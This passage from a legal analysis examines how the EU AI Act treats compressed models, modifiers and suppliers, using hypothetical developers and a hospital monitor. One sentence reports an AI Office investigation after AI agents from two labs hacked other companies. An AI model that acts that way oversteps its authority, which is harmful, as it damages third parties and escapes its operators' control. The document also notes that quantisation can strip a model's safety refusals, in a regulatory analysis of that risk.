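Article 55 requires testing only for models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, whose failures could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as A's. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

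### The open-source exemption

A published the model's weights, which may free A from some of these duties. The provider of a free and open-source model doesn't have to keep documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

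Besides publishing the weights, the provider must license the model so that anyone can obtain, use, change and redistribute it free of charge. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so the model would probably not qualify even though anyone can download it. Providers may sell optional support and forbid particular uses that would seriously endanger the public, provided the restrictions are proportionate.

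An exempt provider must also publish the model's architecture and information on how to use it, covering at least its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means needed to build it into a system. The Commission does not include safety test results in this minimum, so A could qualify for the exemption without giving B the 16-bit model's refusal rates, which B would need to compare with those of its own version.

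### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 8B and many others that run on devices, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

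According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed some of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The Commission can therefore already act against a model developer such as A, but the high-risk duties of a maker of regulated products such as C have not yet begun.

The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how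 developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the Commission's questions to the two companies. These cases concern the companies that train the largest models, so they offer little guidance on how the AI Office would treat a company like B.

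### When a compressed model is still the same model

Many developers compress their own models, and the guidelines deal with this case first. In paragraph 22, the Commission names quantisation, distillation and the merging of weights as ways in which a provider may develop a model. It treats everything the provider does after the main training run, or has someone else do on its behalf, as part of the life of the same model. (Some copies in circulation number the paragraphs up to three higher. The numbers used here match the guidelines' own cross-references.)

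On this reading, Google's phone versions of Gemma 4 are the same model as the 16-bit release. If Google must document Gemma 4, it must keep that documentation up to date as it adds compressed versions. Likewise, if A hires B to quantise the model, the result is legally A's model, and A must document it unless the open-source exemption applies.

Distillation fits this approach less well, because the student is a separate network. An annex to the guidelines sets out how providers should add up the compute used to create a model, and lets them exclude the compute used to train the teacher. That rule is most useful if the student counts as a separate model. It is therefore unclear whether a phone-sized student that a developer distils from its own largest model inherits the teacher's systemic-risk status.

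A company can also become a provider without changing any weights. Suppose A is based outside the EU and its terms clearly exclude use of the model on the EU market. If C builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, paragraph 56 makes C the model's provider. C would then have to provide the documentation for a training run it had no part in.

### The one-third test

B normally compresses A's model on its own initiative, which makes B a modifier. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (Orrick, 2025) points out that the Act itself does not settle who is responsible after such a change. Paragraph 59 of the guidelines fills this gap by treating a modifier as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

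The Commission's indicative criterion, in paragraph 60, is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. For A's model, a third of 7.2 × 10²³ operations is 2.4 × 10²³. A company that retrained all 8 billion weights would have to use about 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, a third of what A used.

Quantisation needs far less computing. Suppose B calibrates its rounding with 128 text samples of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens. B only has to run the text through the model, which takes about two operations per weight per token. The total is 2 × 8 billion × 262,144, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is roughly one 57-millionth of the threshold. It is doubtful whether these operations count at all, because for models without systemic risk the annex includes only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights.

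The table compares several ways of adapting A's model. The amounts of text are assumptions.

| Adaptation | Operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantising with 128 calibration samples | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 57 million times |
| Retraining on ten conversations of 500 tokens, 100 times over | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 10 million times |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |
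| Quantisation-aware training on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5,000 times |
| Distilling into a 2-billion-weight student on 1 trillion tokens | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 times |

The second row resembles the retraining in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which weakened Llama's safety even when the training examples were harmless. Early exit isn't in the table because choosing an exit layer requires no training.

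Distillation comes closest to the threshold. Training the student takes 6 × 2 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²² operations. If the teacher processes the same text to supply its probabilities, this adds 2 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.6 × 10²². The annex excludes the teacher's own training, but for models without systemic risk it does not specify whether the teacher's computation during distillation counts. Even if it does count, the total in this example, 2.8 × 10²², is below both the one-third threshold and the 10²³ mark for a general-purpose model.

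The legal position is harder to predict if the company trains the student on more text. If the teacher's compute counts, the student passes 10²³ FLOP at about 3.6 trillion tokens but reaches a third of A's training compute only at about 8.6 trillion. Between those points, the company could argue that it had merely modified A's model and stayed under the one-third threshold. The AI Office could reply that the student is a new general-purpose model and that the company is its provider because it trained it.

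A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold. For models without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², slightly more than the compute used for the distillation in the table. For models with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵. Most companies can estimate the original training compute if the developer has published the number of weights and training tokens, and the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error.

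The test therefore rarely covers compression, whatever compression does to safety. The worst loss of refusals that Kadadekar measured came from this kind of conversion, which takes little compute. There is also no rule for adding up changes made by different companies. If B quantises the model and D fine-tunes it, each can compare its own work with the threshold and conclude that it is not a provider.

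This also limits what C can do about a bad conversion. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, and according to Mätzler the office has opened a reporting channel for them. But C cannot complain about B this way if B is not a provider.

### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

The Commission first consulted on a much lower threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the April 2025 draft presumed that a modifier was a provider once it used about 3 × 10²¹ operations, whatever the size of the original model. The distillation in the table would have exceeded this about ninefold. The student would also have counted as a general-purpose model, because the draft set the threshold for such models at 10²² operations (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). Quantisation and ordinary fine-tuning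 would still have been far below the threshold for modifiers, so the final version changed little for the most common forms of adaptation.

In its guidelines, the Commission bases the final rule partly on general EU product law, which may treat a product as new after important changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission also expects that anyone who modifies a model with a third of the computing used to train the original will have used a lot of new data. The public and other companies would then have good reason to want a new training summary and new documentation.

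The threshold is one third of the original model's training compute, so that the rule treats models of all sizes equally. Training on a given amount of text takes more operations on a large model than on a small one, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold sooner. The Commission acknowledges in paragraph 64 that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

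The European Commission also gives a political reason in its FAQ. It wants most developers to be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". When the guidelines came out, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10²³ mark. But Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, many of them adaptations by volunteers who could not easily write a copyright policy or appoint a representative in the EU.

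This argument is strongest against imposing the full set of duties on modifiers and weaker against requiring a short disclosure. Under recital 109, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, a modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. B could describe its rounding method and calibration text in a page or two.

Even that page would not have to include results from a new safety test. If B crossed the threshold with a version of A's model, Article 53 would require B to document its tests but not to run any particular one. Lowering the threshold would therefore give C more information about B's changes without ensuring that anyone had measured the refusal rate of the 4-bit version.

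### Whether a loss of safety is a "significant change"

The one-third figure is only an indication. Lawyers at CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, describe significant change as the "core materiality test" and the computing figure as a "rule of thumb". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. So one could argue that B becomes a provider if its compression removes most of a model's refusals, however little computing the compression used.

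The wording of paragraph 62 allows this argument. The Commission expects a model to change significantly when someone modifies it using a third of the computing originally used to train it. That does not rule out a significant change with less computing. In paragraph 16, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

But a loss of refusals doesn't fit easily under any of the three headings. A model that stops refusing has not become more or less general. Its capabilities may not have changed either, since a model that now writes a phishing email could probably have written one before but had been trained to refuse. A change in danger would fit most naturally under systemic risk, but the Act reserves that term for the most advanced models. A's model has no systemic risk in the legal sense, so compression can't significantly change that risk.

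The criterion could even rank a less dangerous modification as the more significant one. Compressing a model to 2 bits may ruin its arithmetic and grammar, which looks like a significant change in capabilities. A 4-bit version that writes as well as the original but has lost its refusals looks like a smaller change, although it is more dangerous because people will use it.

The Commission also favours the calculation in its public explanations. Its answers to frequently asked questions state that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The Commission has said it will base enforcement on its own interpretation, so B could reasonably expect it not to take action. The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose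 AI models* (2025) carries the version of 18 July 2025 and lists no revision, although the Commission has promised to review the text as technology and the market develop.

The argument is stronger for models with systemic risk. With very little computing, a company could remove the safeguards from a very capable open-weight model and greatly increase the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This would fit the wording of paragraph 59, and the company would then owe the testing and risk reduction that Article 55 requires. A court or the AI Office would then have good grounds not to apply the one-third figure. However, few models of that size run on a phone, and an accidental loss of refusals through quantisation would be a harder case than deliberate removal.

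### The largest models and the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others must show compliance in another way, and the Commission warns them to expect more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

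The Code's chapter on safety and security commits signatories to a full assessment of systemic risks before they put a model on the market. It also commits them to lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points that each company defines in advance. A trigger point might be a date, a stage of development, an amount of training compute or a decision to open the model to more users. A company could make the release of a 4-bit version a trigger point, but the Code does not require this.

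The Code contains no separate rule for compressed versions, but some of its general provisions are relevant to them. Signatories accept that their assessments should consider the systems a model will foreseeably run in and the computing resources it will have there. A developer that plans a phone version can foresee that the model will run at lower numerical precision. Signatories must also update their safety report if a material change in the model's capabilities or behaviour undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable.

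A compressed version may qualify for lighter treatment as a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares it with a reference model that has already gone through the full process. For each systemic risk, the developer must show that it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur and that the compressed model scores no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no difference in the compressed model's design, behaviour or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. If these conditions are met, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise expects.

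Compressed models will often pass the capability comparison, because compression rarely makes a model more capable. That comparison does not test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The condition about known differences should cover lost refusals, but a developer that has not tested the compressed version may not know of any. The published evidence of such losses makes it harder for the developer to argue that it could not reasonably have expected them, especially if the compression method retrains the model.

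Outside researchers may not find the problem either. The Code calls for signatories to give independent evaluators access to the most capable version of a model on the market, usually the uncompressed one. It also concentrates on four large-scale dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could assess all four thoroughly without learning whether a compressed model omits a drop in a patient's oxygen level from a nurse's morning summary.

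The original developer may have to account for compression even when another company does it. In paragraph 62, the Commission says the Article 55 duties shift to a modifier above the one-third threshold because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller changes. Anyone who releases open weights can easily foresee quantisation, since intermediaries routinely publish compressed versions. The developer of a large open-weight model would then have to include common 4-bit formats in its risk assessment. A has no such duty for its 8-billion-weight model, and B has none under the one-third test.

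## When the AI Act treats a system's modifier as its provider

The AI Act's rules for finished systems contain no computing threshold. A company can become the provider of a high-risk AI system by changing its weights, by putting its own name on it, or by selling an ordinary chatbot for a medical purpose. B takes on no duties under the rules for models by quantising A's model, but the same change can have legal consequences once the model is part of a product.

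The provider of a high-risk system also has heavier duties than the provider of A's model. Article 9 requires it to test the system before sale, against measures and limits set in advance to suit the system's purpose. For C's medical monitor, a suitable measure might be the share of dangerous falls in oxygen that the morning summary omits. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. The provider must also make human oversight possible, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and monitor the product after sale. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, in which either the provider itself or an independent organisation called a notified body checks that the system meets these requirements.

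### How a system becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. A system for one of these uses is normally high-risk. Devices more often become high-risk under Article 6(1). It applies when the AI system is a product covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

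In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act's definition of "safety component" because the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger any of these. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, automation or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

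The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives less obvious examples, summarised in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Software that times the closing of lift doors may be a safety component even if its purpose is efficiency, because a malfunction could injure someone. A smart thermostat is not one if the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a high bill.

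C might argue that its summary is only user assistance, since the nurse can still look at the raw readings. That argument is weak if nurses use the summary to decide which patients to check first, because a summary that omits a fall in oxygen could then delay treatment. The argument may not matter anyway, because software with a medical purpose is often a medical device in its own right and can then be high-risk without being a component of anything. Under EU medical device law, software that monitors vital signs generally needs a notified body's approval, so the monitor also meets the third-party assessment condition.

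That condition is harder to apply to simpler products. Some product laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply with a law. The draft guidelines treat these self-checked products as high-risk too if the manufacturer has to apply the standards. Osborne Clarke notes that this reading covers more products than many companies had expected. Under the July amendment, manufacturers who can check their own products may continue to do so if they also apply standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A phone or home assistant that needs outside approval only because of radio interference does not meet the condition.

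### Whether medical devices are still covered

The Act's full rules for high-risk systems apply only to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I. For products in Section B, which include vehicles, the laws governing those products have to set equivalent requirements. The July amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A, so the Act's tests for modification still apply to C's monitor. The notified body that examines the monitor as a medical device will check the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure, so C does not need a separate assessment.

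This could change before the rules take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B too, as part of a wider reform of medical device law. The July amendment also requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit parts of the Act because a Section A law already protects people at least as well. The articles it may limit include Article 25, which sets out when a modifier becomes a provider.

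### When the rules begin

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The EU postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

Products already on the market on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so if C lawfully sells a single monitor in July 2028, it can keep selling that design for years under medical device law alone. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

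Under Recital 177 of the Act, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The same test therefore determines whether an old monitor comes under the Act and whether a newer one needs a fresh assessment. This gives C a reason not to change an old monitor, even when an update would make it safer.

### What counts as a substantial modification

In Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, the definition in Article 3(23) is the starting point for deciding which updates create new duties. A change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

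- It changes an AI system, as opposed to a model that nobody has yet built into a system.
- It happens after the system's first supply or first use in the EU.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The amount of computing and the number of weights changed are irrelevant to whether a modification is substantial. Rounding every weight in the monitor may have no legal effect if the summaries stay as accurate as C declared. Changing a single number, such as the oxygen level below which the summary mentions a drop, could be a substantial modification. So could selling the monitor for newborns when C had assessed it only for adults, even if the software stays the same. In Schnurr's comparable example from recruitment,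 an employer uses the vendor's own settings menu to lower the cut-off score for job applicants. This may change the risk to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same.

It is not always clear when a change "affects" compliance. Suppose C's assessment allowed one omitted oxygen fall in 1,000, and the original version omitted one in 2,000. A 4-bit update that omits one in 500 plainly affects compliance. An update that omits one in 1,200 is a less clear case, because it is worse than the original but still within C's limit.

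Schnurr interprets the definition using the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, which gives some support to either view of that second update. Under the guide, a product counts as new if someone changes its performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and the level of risk rises. But software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance with the applicable requirements. The maintenance reading fits the AI Act's wording better, because Article 3(23) refers to compliance and not to any increase in risk. However, that reading depends heavily on C having set a sensible limit.

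Even a safety repair such as Q-resafe could cause a similar dispute. It alters a model's weights and behaviour, so someone reading the Act literally could say that it affects compliance too. Companies might then hesitate to repair a faulty model. Schnurr warns the Commission against a reading so broad that it discourages companies from improving their systems.

C can apply the test only if it measures the compressed version before releasing it. In Kadadekar's experiments, ordinary quality checks missed large drops in refusals, and they could also miss a rise in omissions. C would need to repeat the safety tests from its original assessment.

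The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, so it needs a new conformity assessment. Under the Blue Guide, the company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This helps C much more if it has only redesigned a screen than if it has quantised the model, because quantisation could alter any part of the model's behaviour.

### How a company takes over the provider's duties

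Article 25 sets out when a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that another company developed. The table follows the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online edition.

| Provision | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 25(1)(a) | Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | A hospital supplier sells C's monitor under its own brand |
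| 25(1)(b) | Substantially modifies a high-risk system already on the market, which remains high-risk | A maintenance firm installs a 4-bit model that omits too many oxygen falls |
| 25(1)(c) | Changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk | A start-up sells a general chat assistant as a patient monitor |
| 25(3) | Makes a Section A product and supplies a high-risk safety component for it under its own name | C buys the summary software from D and sells it as part of the monitor |

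Under Article 25(1), the new provider replaces the old one for the system in question, although the old provider generally has to cooperate with it. Rebranding has this effect even if the company makes no technical changes. The hospital supplier therefore becomes the provider of a product containing a 4-bit model, whether or not it knows anything about quantisation. The Act allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently.

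Article 25(3) deals with components that the product's maker did not develop. C is the provider if it sells the summary software with the monitor under C's name, even if D wrote the software and chose B's version of the model. C is also the provider if it later adds the software, under its own name, to monitors that hospitals already own. If D sells the app to hospitals under D's name and the app is high-risk, D is the provider of the app.

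The table omits A and B because they supply models, and Article 25(1) applies to changes in systems. B publishes its 4-bit version for others to build on, so it does not modify a high-risk system, even if compression makes the model much less safe. B's position would be different if it installed the compressed model on monitors that C had already sold.

### The monitor in four cases

The timing of a change can matter as much as the change itself. In the following cases, C supplies the summary as part of the monitor and first sells the monitor in September 2028, after the high-risk rules begin to apply.

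Suppose B compresses A's model to 4 bits and C builds the result into the monitor before the first sale. B's compression does not count as modifying a system, because no system was on the market yet. C is therefore the provider from the start, whether or not the compression was substantial. C must assess the monitor with the 4-bit model inside it and cannot rely on A's test results for the 16-bit version instead. If the monitor omits too many falls in oxygen, C is not allowed to sell it, even if B's rounding caused all the omissions.

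The same reasoning applies to later production runs. If C first sells the monitor with an 8-bit model and starts fitting a 4-bit model at the factory in 2030, the new units reach the market with the 4-bit model, so C must assess that version before selling them.

Suppose C sends the 4-bit model as an update to monitors that hospitals already use, to make room for another feature. Because the monitors are already on the market, the update can be a substantial modification, depending on whether C planned for it in the original assessment and whether the monitors still meet the requirements. If it is substantial, C needs a new conformity assessment before sending it out. Either way, C remains the provider, so the hospital can hold it to the same requirements as before.

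In the third case, a hospital pays a maintenance firm to install the same 4-bit model without C's involvement. If the change is substantial, the firm becomes the provider of the altered monitors and must put them through a conformity assessment. C remains the provider of all the others. If the hospital's own technicians do the work, the hospital becomes the provider, because Article 25(1) also applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. If the firm is instead carrying out C's instructions, the change is better understood as C's own.

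The maintenance firm may be unable to tell whether its changes make it a provider. It would need to know what changes C had planned, what limits C had set and how often the original version omitted an oxygen fall. C records all this in technical documentation that it keeps for authorities and its notified body, and a maintenance firm has no general right to see it. A firm that runs no tests could install a dangerous model without realising that it has become a provider.

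C may not find out either, because, as Schnurr points out, the Act does not appear to require a modifier to notify the original provider. If the change is not substantial, C remains the provider of a monitor running a model it did not choose. If the change is substantial, the duties pass to the firm that made it, which may have neither the staff nor the data to fulfil them. The rule is reasonable in principle, since that firm made the change, but it works only if somebody notices the change and tests the result.

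In the fourth case, a start-up adapts a general chat assistant that runs on a tablet without changing the model's weights. It connects the assistant to an oxygen sensor, instructs it to report dangerous drops in oxygen, and sells the result as a bedside monitor. The start-up becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c) because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. If the assistant runs on a 4-bit model that another company compressed, the start-up has to test that model as part of its monitor. Schnurr describes a similar case, where a company builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs to a general assistant and asking for a ranked shortlist.

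Less deliberate uses are harder to classify. A nurse might paste the night's readings into the hospital's general assistant and ask for a summary. Schnurr discusses human resources staff who use an assistant to summarise CVs but rank the applicants themselves, and finds it unclear whether their employer becomes a provider. Counting such uses would turn many ordinary users into providers, but excluding them all could let hospitals come to rely on a tool that nobody had tested on patients' readings. An AI agent that plans its own work might also take on a high-risk task without anyone deciding that it should.

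The company that sold the assistant may also be responsible. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, explains that the draft treats a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses unless its provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising shows the assistant at a patient's bedside. On this reading, the company could have been the provider of a high-risk system before the start-up became involved.

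### Changes planned in advance

C may be able to avoid a new assessment of its 4-bit update by planning the update from the start. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after sale, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change during the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

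Compression does not fit this provision well, because a model that C compresses in the laboratory is not learning from use. C can instead rely on the general definition in Article 3(23), which excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned. However, the definition does not specify how detailed the plan has to be. If C stated only that it "may later optimise the model", it would have foreseen compression in a loose sense, but the notified body would have nothing to assess.

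A plan that specifies only the number of bits would be too vague, because Chen and colleagues' 4-bit versions of one model differed widely in safety. C might instead commit to one named compression method and one fixed set of calibration text. It could also commit to running each compressed version on 10,000 recorded nights, and to withholding the update if the summaries omit more than one in every 1,000 falls in oxygen.

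An update also has to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Schnurr notes that providers have some choice over how wide to make them. A broader initial assessment takes more work but lets the provider make more changes later without a new assessment.

Even a well-planned update can cause trouble in another company's product. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and an early-warning system on the ward uses that estimate to set its alarms. The alarms are more sensitive for high-risk patients and less sensitive for low-risk ones, to spare staff constant false alerts. The vendor of the first system then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients.

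This update is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendor of the early-warning system validated its alarms using the old estimates, so the alarms may now work less well even though nobody has changed them. The test in Article 3(23) applies to one system at a time, so it can miss a risk created by the connection between two systems. The same problem would arise if C's monitor took its alarm settings from another company's software.

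### Which updates should count

Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish a list of technical and organisational changes that may affect compliance. The list would include changes to the model itself, such as fine-tuning on different data, distillation and architectural modifications. It would also cover new tools and instructions, changes to filters and safety thresholds, and changes to human oversight. Being on the list would not by itself make a change substantial. Schnurr suggests that the Commission add performance thresholds where feasible, along with examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. EU guidance on medical devices already includes such examples for software.

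Distillation is a strong candidate, because C could hardly describe replacing a teacher model with its student as routine maintenance. Early exit and layer removal would fit under architectural modifications. Schnurr does not name quantisation or ordinary pruning, but the measured losses of refusals are a good reason to add them, particularly where the compression method retrains the model. A company might otherwise take their omission to mean that they are harmless.

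Several changes that each look harmless can also add up to a substantial modification. C might reduce the model from 16 bits to 8, then to 4 a few months later, and prune some channels the following year, with each version only slightly worse than the last. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification, though the office would have to weigh the extra burden on companies. More simply, C could compare each new version with the one in its original assessment, not just with the previous version.

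Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. CERRE states that its members are not responsible for the content and that the views are the author's own. Still, companies that frequently update their software would benefit from the paper's recommendation that routine updates should normally fall outside the test. The proposed review of accumulated updates would give those companies more work, so the paper does not consistently favour its supporters.

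### What guidance and standards exist

Under *Article 96*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but there is no deadline. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July. That draft can help C decide whether its monitor is high-risk, but whether a 4-bit update is substantial is a question for the guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission also has until 1 August 2027 to explain how companies should combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the Section A product laws.

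Technical standards are also late. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they have published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

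A quality management standard can help C organise its testing and keep records, but it does not set how many omitted falls in oxygen are acceptable or how C should test a model after compression. Until the other standards are ready, C and its notified body will have to work out both themselves.

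## What suppliers must hand over and what contracts shift

C has to test its monitor with the 4-bit model inside it, but B knows how it rounded the weights and A knows how it trained them. Article 25 of the AI Act sets two duties to share such knowledge. Article 25(2) applies to a company that loses its role as provider because another company has taken over its system. Article 25(4) applies to companies that supply parts of a high-risk system. For C's monitor, both duties take effect on 2 August 2028, along with the other high-risk rules.

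Neither duty covers cars, because Article 25 is not among the few articles that apply directly to Section B products, which include cars. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, sets out that list. So a carmaker that distils a driving model from NVIDIA's Alpamayo has to obtain the information it needs through its supplier agreements.

### What a displaced provider owes

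Suppose a maintenance firm installs a 4-bit model in monitors that C has already sold, and the change is substantial. The firm becomes the provider of those monitors, and C has to help it comply with the Act. The original Article 25(2) described this help only in general terms. The amended text, which the AI Act Service Desk publishes, adds three items that C must supply where they are relevant:

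- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's obligations
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

If C knows that the summaries become unreliable when a sensor slips off a patient's finger, it has to tell the firm. It may also have to let the firm try the altered monitor on C's test equipment.

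C's duty begins only when the firm becomes the provider, so it does not help a firm that is still working out whether its change is substantial. The Act also does not clearly require the firm to tell C what it has done. C would not find out from the EU's public database of high-risk systems, because providers have to register systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III, not medical devices. C could protect itself by requiring hospitals to report changes, or by building the monitor to accept only model files that C has digitally signed.

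A company can avoid the duty under Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This option suits the seller of a general chat assistant that a start-up turns into a bedside monitor, but it is of little use to C, whose monitor is high-risk from the start. In the paper on modifications, Schnurr asks what form such a restriction must take and whether the seller must also add technical safeguards to enforce it.

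A and B have no duties under Article 25(2), because they put models on the market, not systems. Any duty they have to help C comes from Article 25(4).

### What suppliers must agree in writing

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and each of its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access or other assistance the supplier will give. This assistance must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and enable the provider to comply fully with the Act. Both parties must make the agreement, so if C uses B's model without one, both B and C are in breach.

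The original text covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, and the July amendment added AI models. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that officials in the European Parliament had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. Article 25 now names models but contains no penalty, so an authority that wanted to fine B would need a basis elsewhere in the Act or in national law.

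Suppliers are exempt if they make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, publicly available under a free and open-source licence. Oddly, A's open licence may free it from the Article 53 duty to inform companies that build on its model, but not from the Article 25(4) duty to reach an agreement with C. A speech recogniser or another single-purpose model under the same licence would probably be exempt as a component.

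### Whether the duty covers B

B's published 4-bit model is now plainly an "AI model". It is still general-purpose after compression, so B cannot use the open-source exemption. B used far less than a third of A's training compute, so it does not count as the model's provider and has no duties under the rules for models. But Article 25(4) applies to any third party that supplies a model, so B can still have a duty to help C.

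B's quantisation toolchain, the software with which C or D converts a model for B's chip, is a harder case, but it is probably a tool in the Act's sense. Article 25(4) covers tools that are "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, and B could object that the conversion software stays on D's computer and never reaches the monitor. But Recital 88, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mentions tools for retraining, testing and integrating models into software, and most of those never reach the finished product either. The software that B supplies to run the model on the chip is certainly a component.

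The exemption covers open-source toolchains such as llama.cpp but not proprietary ones, even if B gives them away. Schnurr (2026) makes a similar point in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* about web services, which are often free to use but rarely come with an open-source licence.

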